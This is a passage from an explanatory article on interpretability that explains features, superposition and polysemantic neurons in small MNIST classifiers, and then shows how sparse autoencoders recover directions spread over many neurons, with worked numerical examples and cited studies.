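# Sparse autoencoders from tiny MNIST networks to large models: finding features beyond single neurons

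## What is a feature, and why might no single neuron carry it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network. It represents that activity using a few components from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each component has a meaning a person can state. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers turned to it because examining a network one neuron at a time, the most obvious approach, often gives confusing results. The reasons are easiest to see in a very small network.

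### A network that reads digits

Researchers usually train such a network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, from 0 to 9. They normally use 60,000 images for training and keep 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives it as a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel.

A multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest types of neural network, passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs x, weights w and bias b, the neuron's output is then ReLU(w·x + b). Training adjusts the weights and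 biases in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors. A digit classifier might have 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 32 neurons, and ten outputs, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest output.

For any one image, each of the 32 hidden neurons outputs one number. Together these numbers form the layer's activation vector, a point in a 32-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. The ten outputs depend on the image only through this vector, so it must encode anything about the image that affects the answer.

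### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In a digit network, features might include a closed loop in the upper half of the image or a horizontal stroke at the top. A loop visible in the image is not a feature if the activation vector doesn't encode it.

Researchers disagree about which properties count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand is too strict, because a protein-folding system such as AlphaFold may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised. They loosely defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and conceded that this definition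 is slightly circular.

The choice of definition matters because the same neuron can appear to mix several features under one definition and represent a single feature under another. Suppose a hidden neuron is active for 4s and 9s. It may be mixing two digits, or it may be tracking the long right-hand stroke that both digits share. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) describes a case without this ambiguity, in which the input features are independent random variables that do not interact in the process generating the data. A neuron that combines such features is mixing separate things, but the features of handwritten digits may not meet these conditions.

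A direction is a fixed weighting over all the neurons of a layer. To read an activation vector along a direction, one multiplies each neuron's output by its weight and adds up the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is non-zero. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, so that an activation vector is approximately a sum

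x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input and wᵢ is its direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". There is also an argument from how the layers work. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of this layer's outputs, so it can pick up a feature in a single step if that feature is a direction. The hypothesis does not cover everything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, cite language-model studies in which some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts take up several dimensions.

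### Why the neuron axes are special

A layer of 32 neurons has infinitely many directions, and its neurons are only 32 of them. Those 32 might deserve special attention because of the ReLU. Without it, the layer would only pass on weighted sums. One could then rotate all its activation vectors and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights. The network's outputs would stay the same, but every neuron would represent something different, so there would be little reason to study single neurons.

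The ReLU prevents this because it acts on each neuron's number separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes the ReLU acts along are not interchangeable with others. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

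Experiments support the idea that the elementwise function creates the preference. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a small MNIST network with 24 neurons that applied tanh, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, along axes other than the neurons' own. The activation vectors clustered around the tanh's axes after training, but not before. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a test, in larger image networks, of how well single neurons match concepts that people had named in advance. Earlier work on the image classifier AlexNet had found fewer matches after rotating the neuron axes. Rotation made no such difference in a ResNet-50, another image classifier, whose ReLU the experimenters had removed at the relevant point.

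Despite this preference, training does not always arrive at the same set of neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compares networks trained from different random starting weights and finds that their neurons do not match up well, even though arbitrarily rotating the axes within one network is harmful. A neuron in one digit classifier may therefore have no counterpart in another with the same design and accuracy.

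### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons in machine learning back to 2016. A much-repeated example from 2017 is a neuron in an image network that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Several mechanisms can produce polysemantic neurons, and they call for different remedies.

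The mildest case is rotation. Suppose two features have directions at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, with weights of size 0.71. Shi and colleagues stress that this loses no information, because rotating the axes back gives each feature its own axis. A ReLU makes this arrangement harder to achieve. Its outputs are never negative, so a feature that appears alone must have a direction without negative weights, and two such directions are at right angles only if they share no neurons. A baseline above zero avoids this restriction, because activations can then fall as well as rise. Elhage and colleagues found that when small networks had a bias in the hidden layer, training made the biases positive and the neurons behaved as if the ReLU were absent.

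Features can also come to share a neuron by accident during training, which is called incidental polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this happens even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so some neuron will by chance be slightly correlated with a given feature, and training amplifies that correlation. If there is also some pressure to keep activations sparse, the neuron most correlated with a feature at the start tends to end up representing all of it, and a neuron that starts out most correlated with two features can end up representing both. This starting overlap is common. Thirty-two features form 496 pairs, and in a layer of 32 neurons each pair has a 1-in-32 chance of starting with the same most-correlated neuron, so an average of 15.5 pairs will overlap. Training separates some of these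 pairs. Others persist because sharing a neuron causes no error as long as the two features never occur in the same input, so the effect should be weaker for features that often appear together.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, also favours spreading a feature over many neurons, because a feature that depends on one neuron vanishes whenever that neuron is off. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats the layers as a noisy channel. If each of N layers loses a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its information, while a code that spreads each item over many neurons can keep about 1 − D through all the layers. With a fifth of the neurons off in each of five layers, the first code keeps 33 per cent and the second about 80 per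 cent. This spreading makes single neurons harder to interpret and uses capacity that could have held more features.

The remaining mechanism is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer can have only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, without reference to single neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to within a stated error.

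Polysemantic neurons alone are thus weak evidence of superposition. Polysemanticity can even increase while superposition decreases. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds. They found that dropout, a known cause of polysemantic neurons, lowers this number.

### A model with known features

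In a trained digit classifier nobody knows the true list of features, so nobody can check directly whether it exceeds the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues got round this by inventing the features themselves. Their toy model takes a list f of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore the list:

x = Wf
f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is an m-by-n table of weights whose column i is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Multiplying the compressed vector x by the transpose Wᵀ gives the dot product of x with each of these directions, and b holds one bias per feature. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between f and f′, counting errors more heavily for features marked as important.

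Written out for a single feature, the restored value is

f′ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference, the false reading that other active features cause because their directions overlap with wᵢ. If all directions are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero, but then only m features fit.

What the model learns depends on the sparsity, S. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions, and inputs in which every feature is always active, the model gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and doesn't represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The pattern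 was much the same in larger versions, such as 80 features in 20 dimensions. A comparison model without the ReLU never represented more than m features at any sparsity.

An example with two features in one dimension shows why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. Shi and colleagues analyze features that are either 0 or 1, each independently active with probability p. The two features are stored as an opposed pair, x = f₁ − f₂, so that ReLU(x) reads the first and ReLU(−x) reads the second. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when x = 0 and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. A purely linear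 readout gains much less from sharing because it leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear readout therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved that superposition can be the better solution in a similar model, which has no bias and raises each number to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. If features don't overlap, or the model is linear, the best possible reduction in error is of order p·m. With overlap and a cube as the non-linear function, it is of order p·m³, provided that features are very rare (p below about 1/m³) and there are more than m³ of them. The proof does not show whether training finds this solution in a larger network with other data.

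The compressed layer in the basic toy model has no ReLU, so its axes are not privileged and it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer in a variant with ten features and five neurons, and the features then lined up with neurons. When the inputs were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several, and one network could contain both kinds. The team trained 1,000 copies for each setting shown and kept the one with the lowest error, so these patterns describe the best solutions rather than a typical run. They were also cautious about how far the results apply to real networks, where nobody controls the features or their sparsity.

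### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, the directions of five features, A, B, C, D and E, are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, each with length 1. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart.

If A alone is active with strength 1, the reading along A is 1. Its neighbours B and E each read 0.31 although they are inactive, and C and D read −0.81. The ReLU alone sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 on every feature brings B and E to zero as well, leaving only A, at 0.69 instead of 1.

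| Active features | Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | after bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | raw reading | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and B | after bias and ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C | after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

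Longer directions can make up for the loss of strength, and Elhage and colleagues saw trained models lengthen their directions for this reason. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 comes back as 1. But a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as only 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 disappears.

When A and C are active together, their directions are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, leaving a sum that points straight at B. After the bias and the ReLU, the outputs for A and C are zero, while the output for B, which is not in the input, is 0.31. No decoder can fix this in general, because A and C at full strength produce exactly the same two numbers as B alone at strength 0.62. Of the ten possible pairs, the five that are 144 degrees apart fail in this way, while the five neighbouring pairs are decoded correctly. If all five features are active at equal strength,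 their directions sum to zero, and the result is identical to that of an empty input.

The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features are rarely active together. In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was active on 5 per cent of inputs, so exactly one of the five was active on about 20 per cent of inputs, and two or more on about 2 per cent. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81 per cent of inputs and the readings would be mostly wrong. It also matters which features are active together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, training tended to set their directions at right angles or, when there wasn't enough space, close to each other. It placed features that never occur together in opposite directions.

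Scherlis and colleagues measure this crowding by capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. These fractions can add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has two fifths of a dimension, which adds up to exactly two. A wider layer allows smaller overlaps. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest absolute overlap is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))), the Welch bound. This limit is 0.61 for five features in two dimensions and 0.13 for 64 features in 32 dimensions. With overlaps near 0.13, several features can be active at once before their interference obscures a real signal. Reading them back then requires knowing their directions, which a sparse autoencoder has to estimate from the activation vectors alone.

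## What do single neurons show in a tiny MNIST network, and where do they stop?

A digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons and ten outputs has 50,890 parameters: 50,176 weights into the hidden layer, 640 weights out of it, and 74 biases. One person could inspect all 64 neurons in an afternoon, checking each one's incoming weights, the images that activate it most, its contribution to each output, and the effect of removing it.

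### Reading one neuron

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has one incoming weight per pixel, so we can draw its 784 weights as a 28-by-28 picture, with positive weights in one colour and negative weights in another. The neuron's weighted sum is high when ink falls on the positive regions and not on the negative ones. The picture is noisy near the border, where pixels are black in almost every image. Training does not adjust a weight whose input is always zero, so border weights keep their random starting values unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. We can't draw neurons in later layers this way because they don't receive pixels.

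To find the images that activate a neuron most, one runs the 10,000 test images through the network and sorts them by the neuron's output. The average output for each digit is a useful check, because the top images are only a tiny part of the data. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) condenses these averages into a class selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

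where μ_max is the highest of the ten class averages and μ_rest is the mean of the other nine. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all digits and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. It can mislead in both directions. A neuron with a little information about every class scores low, while a neuron that responds equally to 3s and 8s and to nothing else scores 0.8.

The third step uses the outgoing weights. Output k is

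zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ hⱼuₖⱼ,

where hⱼ is the output of hidden neuron j, uₖⱼ is its weight to output k, and bₖ is the bias. The contribution of neuron j to digit k is therefore hⱼuₖⱼ, and the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the output. Only differences between outputs matter, so a neuron that adds 2 to all ten has no effect on the answer.

Ablation means setting hⱼ to zero and running the network again. With a single hidden layer, this subtracts exactly hⱼuₖⱼ from each output, so for one image it gives no information beyond the contributions. It is useful for counting how many answers change across the whole test set.

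### Ablations in a trained network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed neurons one at a time from a similar MNIST network. It had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, no biases, and 94.6 per cent accuracy. In the first hidden layer, the effect of removal varied greatly from neuron to neuron.

| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on particular digits |
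|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Neuron 19 is the easiest to name, but several others matter more to the network. Neuron 12 matters most and supports four digits. All four usually contain a long downward stroke, so the neuron may track that stroke, but ablation alone can't confirm this. Removing neuron 3 improved accuracy on 5s, which suggests that training had made the network misclassify some 5s because this let it classify a larger number of other digits correctly.

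The weight pictures matched the ablation results. Removing neurons 6, 11, 13 or 18 did little harm, and their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks and found that the neurons whose weights had changed most were generally the ones that mattered most.

Removing neurons in pairs showed a weakness of single ablations. With both neurons of one pair removed, the network misread more than half of the 6s, although it had read the same images correctly when either neuron alone was removed. Each neuron could make up for the loss of the other, so a small effect from a single ablation doesn't mean that a neuron is irrelevant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single ablations could explain why studies of class-selective neurons disagree. It also points out that ablation tests what a trained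 network depends on, and cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn the task.

### An invented neuron for 3 and 8

The following example is invented. Neuron A responds to the two right-hand curves that 3s and 8s share. Its outgoing weights are +1 to outputs 3 and 8 and 0 to the rest. Neuron B responds to ink on the left-hand side, which closes the loops of an 8. Its outgoing weights are −1 to output 3, +1 to output 8 and 0 to the rest. A typical 3 gives A = 3 and B = 0, while a typical 8 gives A = 3 and B = 2. For both images, the biases and the other 62 neurons together add 0.5 to output 3, −0.5 to output 8 and 1.0 to output 5, and all other outputs are lower.

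| Image | Neuron removed | Output 3 | Output 8 | Output 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 8 | none | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 8 | A | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 8 | B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3 |

The four ways of reading neuron A give different impressions. Its weights show two curves, its top images are a mixture of 3s and 8s, and it contributes equally to both outputs. But removing it changes the answer for the 3 and not for the 8, so someone using only ablation might label it a neuron for 3s. None of these readings is wrong. The answer for the 8 stays the same without A because neuron B also supports it, while the answer for the 3 has no similar support.

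A raises the outputs for 3 and 8 by the same amount, so it separates them from the other digits but not from each other. B separates 3 from 8. If the layer also contained a copy of A, removing A would not change any answer in the table, even though A's weights would be the same.

The network's choice between 3 and 8 depends on output 3 minus output 8. Apart from a constant, this difference measures the neurons' activations along a direction that generally has many non-zero weights. The classifier therefore already combines neurons along directions to reach an answer, whether or not any of its neurons has a clear meaning.

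### Random directions can look meaningful too

Szegedy and colleagues questioned the focus on single neurons in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The usual practice was to collect the images that gave the highest output for one neuron and look for a common property. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in activation space, first using MNIST test images and a convolutional network trained on MNIST. The top images for a single neuron resembled each other, and so did those for a random direction. They found the same in AlexNet. They concluded that the information lies in the activation space as a whole, and doubted that networks assign separate properties to separate neurons.

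Their evidence was a set of image rows compared by eye. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested the claim with a score. They took images in which people had labelled up to 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, and measured how well the region where a neuron was most active overlapped with each concept. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer contained the same information. When they retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

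In AlexNet, single neurons matched human concepts far more often than random directions did, which fits the idea of a privileged basis. But other directions can also be meaningful, and a network can use them too. The result covers only the concepts that were tested, and a small digit network may behave differently.

The comparison by Szegedy and colleagues works better as a warning that top-activating images can make almost any direction look meaningful. Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured the effect in a language model, using sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top sets for neurons, 82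 per cent of the top sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about song titles in one collection and to historical events in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to similar sentences lying close together in activation space. The same reasoning applies to digits, since slanted 1s have similar activation vectors and form a cluster, as do round 0s. Along any direction, some cluster lies furthest out, and the top images tend to come from it, so they look alike even if the direction has no particular meaning.

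In the 64-neuron classifier, a direction can have consistent top images and still have no effect on the answer. The answer depends only on the differences between the ten outputs, and nine weighted sums of the neurons determine these differences. That leaves at least 55 dimensions of the hidden layer along which changing the activations doesn't change the answer. A description based on top images therefore needs two more checks: whether it holds across the full range of activations, including on images from another source, and whether removing the direction changes the outputs.

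### Directions from the weights alone

Another approach avoids choosing images at all and calculates directions from the weights. It requires a different kind of hidden layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together and has no ReLU. For input x, neuron a computes

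gₐ = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x),

where wₐ and vₐ are its two lists of incoming weights. Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the pair xᵢxⱼ has the weight wₐᵢvₐⱼ. These pair weights form a square table called an interaction matrix.

The calculation for one digit then goes as follows. The output for the digit is a weighted sum of the neurons, so one adds up their interaction matrices with the same weights. The result is a single matrix Q, and the output is xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can replace each entry of Q with the average of itself and its mirror image across the diagonal without changing the output. This makes Q symmetric, and a standard theorem then allows one to write it as

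Q = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + …,

where the eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue λ is an ordinary number. The output becomes

λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on only one eigenvector. A term is evidence for the digit if its eigenvalue is positive and against it if negative. The size of the eigenvalue indicates how much the term matters, so one can keep only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

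For example, a layer with two inputs and the output 2x₁x₂ has a matrix Q with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −1. The output is therefore ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)², which multiplies out to 2x₁x₂. The first term raises the output as total ink increases, and the second lowers it as the difference between the two pixels grows.

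Q adds up the effects of the individual neurons, so this description no longer shows them separately. The eigenvectors are directions in the space of the layer's inputs. In the MNIST models, these inputs are weighted sums of pixels, so one can convert an eigenvector back into an image.

For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Pearce and colleagues also compared networks of the same size from separate training runs and found that their top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. This consistency is an advantage over single neurons, which often have no match in a separately trained network. *Weight-based Decomposition*,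 an earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), reports that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one per cent.

*Bilinear MLPs* reports two further tests of the eigenvectors beyond visual inspection. The first used a puzzle in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles a particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden target. In the second, masks built from the eigenvectors were added to the test images. They reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, so the network was relying on those directions.

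Eigenvectors can still be hard to interpret. In the earlier paper, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and Pearce and colleagues expected it to cancel the effect of the 4s. So an eigenvector's meaning can depend on the others, much as neuron A's depends on B. Because of the squaring, one eigenvector can also respond to two opposite patterns, such as 1s with different slants. The eigenvectors for a digit are at right angles to each other, so they cannot match features whose directions overlap.

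The main limitation is that the exact calculation doesn't apply to a ReLU network. One has to train a bilinear network instead, and its directions may differ from those of the original. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, partly get round this by fitting a quadratic function to an ordinary ReLU network and calculating that function's eigenvectors. On artificial images with the same averages and correlations as each MNIST digit class, the quadratic function explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. When they removed the four strongest directions of a simpler, linear approximation from the input images, the original ReLU network's accuracy fell below 50 per cent, so the approximation had found directions that were important for its classifications.

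Both methods start from an output whose meaning is known, such as "this is a 5". The middle layers of a deep network have no such labels, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to supply the output directions there.

### What an unclear neuron is evidence for

If a neuron in the 64-neuron classifier responds to both 3s and 8s, it makes sense to look for directions that separate the two. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) supports this approach. It reports that in larger image networks, directions found by clustering activation vectors were easier to interpret than single neurons. However, its interpretability score is the average similarity among a direction's top images, so it shares the weaknesses of judging a direction by its top images.

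An unclear neuron does not prove superposition, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features would not prove it either. Showing superposition in this layer would require evidence of more than 64 features, each recoverable from the layer's 64 activations.

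## How does a sparse autoencoder find directions spread over many neurons?

Finding features from activation vectors alone means estimating the directions together with how strongly each one is present in each vector. In 1996, neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on the same problem with photographs. They used a method called sparse coding, which looks for a set of patterns that can build small patches of natural images, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found were short edges at different positions and angles, similar to the stimuli that activate simple cells in the visual cortex.

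O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the quantity that sparse coding minimises as

Σ ( ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ ).

The sum runs over all inputs x. D is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the directions, and α is the code, the list of strengths for one input. The term ‖x − Dα‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. The term ‖α‖₁, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values of the strengths, and λ sets the weight of the L1 term relative to the error. Training alternates between finding the best code for each input with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary with the codes fixed, while keeping every column at length 1.

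The search for codes is slow because it starts over for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder, a single layer of weights that computes the code in one pass.

### The algorithm

Take the digit classifier with 64 hidden neurons, and suppose we want a dictionary of 512 directions. The ratio of the two numbers, here 8, is the expansion factor. We first run the 60,000 training images through the finished classifier and store the activation vector x for each. The classifier's weights don't change from this point on, and the autoencoder receives neither the images nor their labels. It encodes and decodes each vector as follows:

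z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has 512 entries, one for each of the autoencoder's hidden units, which are called latents. Each latent takes a weighted sum of the 64 neurons, adds a bias from b_enc and applies a ReLU. In the decoder, column i of W_dec is the direction in activation space that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and these columns form the dictionary. The encoder subtracts a baseline vector, b_dec, and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to account for differences from that baseline. The autoencoder has 66,112 parameters, more than the 50,890 in the classifier it is meant to explain.

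Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over the stored vectors. The second term is the L1 penalty. It needs no absolute values because a ReLU never gives a negative output. After each training step we rescale the decoder columns to length 1, for a reason that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, spell out. Doubling a column and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Without a fixed length, training could make the penalty as small as it liked without making the code any sparser.

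After training, each column assigns a weight to each of the 64 neurons, and sorting the images by a latent's activation shows which ones activate it most strongly. L0, the average number of latents active per input, measures how sparse the code is.

A sparse autoencoder can find directions spread over many neurons because its sparsity penalty applies to the latents, not the neurons. Rotating all the activation vectors, and the autoencoder's weights to match, would leave the reconstruction error and the latents' activations unchanged. A direction with weight on all 64 neurons therefore adds no more to the loss than one with weight on a single neuron. The neuron axes could still be the best dictionary if the layer's features lined up with its neurons. Without the penalty, they would always be among the best, because the hidden neurons' outputs are never negative, so 64 latents could each copy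 one neuron and reconstruct every vector perfectly.

Training can turn a latent's column away from a single neuron's axis. On each input, it moves the column of an active latent by an amount proportional to the latent's activation times the remaining error, x − x̂. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the baseline is zero, and a latent's column starts as (1, 0). If the latent's activation is 0.71 on the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), the reconstruction is (0.71, 0) and the error is (0, 0.71). With a learning rate of 0.1, the column becomes (1, 0.1), and rescaling it to length 1 gives a direction about 6 degrees from the first axis. More inputs of this kind turn the column further, until it lies at 45 degrees and gives both neurons equal weight.

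### Two neurons and three directions

Now suppose the dictionary for these two neurons contains three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71). Adding 0.71 of A to 0.71 of B gives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71) exactly, and so does 1 of C alone. The coefficients add up to 1.41 with A and B but only 1 with C, so the L1 penalty favours C.

The exact descriptions are not the cheapest ones, however. If C has coefficient c, the loss is

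(1 − c)² + λc,

which is lowest at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.9, although the true strength is 1.

| Description | Coefficients | Squared error | Sum of coefficients | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, exact | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| A and B, lowest loss | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| C, exact | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| C, lowest loss | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

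This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. When a single latent is active, shrinkage lowers its coefficient by λ/2 whatever the feature's true strength, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. At λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 loses a tenth of its strength, and a feature of strength 0.2 loses half. A feature weaker than 0.1 gets a coefficient of zero. A smaller λ reduces shrinkage but makes more latents active.

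The preference for C can cause a more serious mistake if the network has no single feature in that direction, and A and B are separate features that happened to occur together. In a digit classifier, A might stand for an upper loop and B for a long stroke on the right. A 9 has both, so C would be a latent for 9s. People would find that latent easy to interpret whether the network represents 9s as a unit or the two parts separately, so they can't use its clear meaning to tell which is true.

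More varied data only partly solves the problem. If A and B also occur on their own, a dictionary with just two latents has to contain A and B, because no other pair reconstructs all the vectors. But with a third latent, training can lower the penalty by adding C, even when A and B occur together in unequal strengths. Writing the vector (0.9, 0.3) as 0.9 of A plus 0.3 of B gives a penalty of 1.20, while writing it as 0.60 of A plus 0.42 of C gives 1.02. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore include combinations that the network may not treat as features. And if A and B always occur together in the same proportion, nothing in the activation vectors distinguishes them from C.

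### Other ways to make the code sparse

Several later designs try to correct shrinkage, which happens because the L1 penalty that switches unneeded latents off also weakens the ones that stay on. A gated SAE separates these effects by computing two values for each latent, one that determines whether it is on and another that determines its strength. The penalty applies only to the first value, so it no longer lowers the strength.

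A TopK SAE keeps the K largest readings and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. K therefore controls L0 directly, and nothing shrinks the remaining activations. In the two-neuron example, K = 1 gives C a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.9. With K = 2, A plus B and C alone are both possible descriptions and have the same loss, so TopK removes the shrinkage but doesn't determine which description is correct. It also assigns the same number of latents to every input, although a plain 1 may need fewer than an ornate 8.

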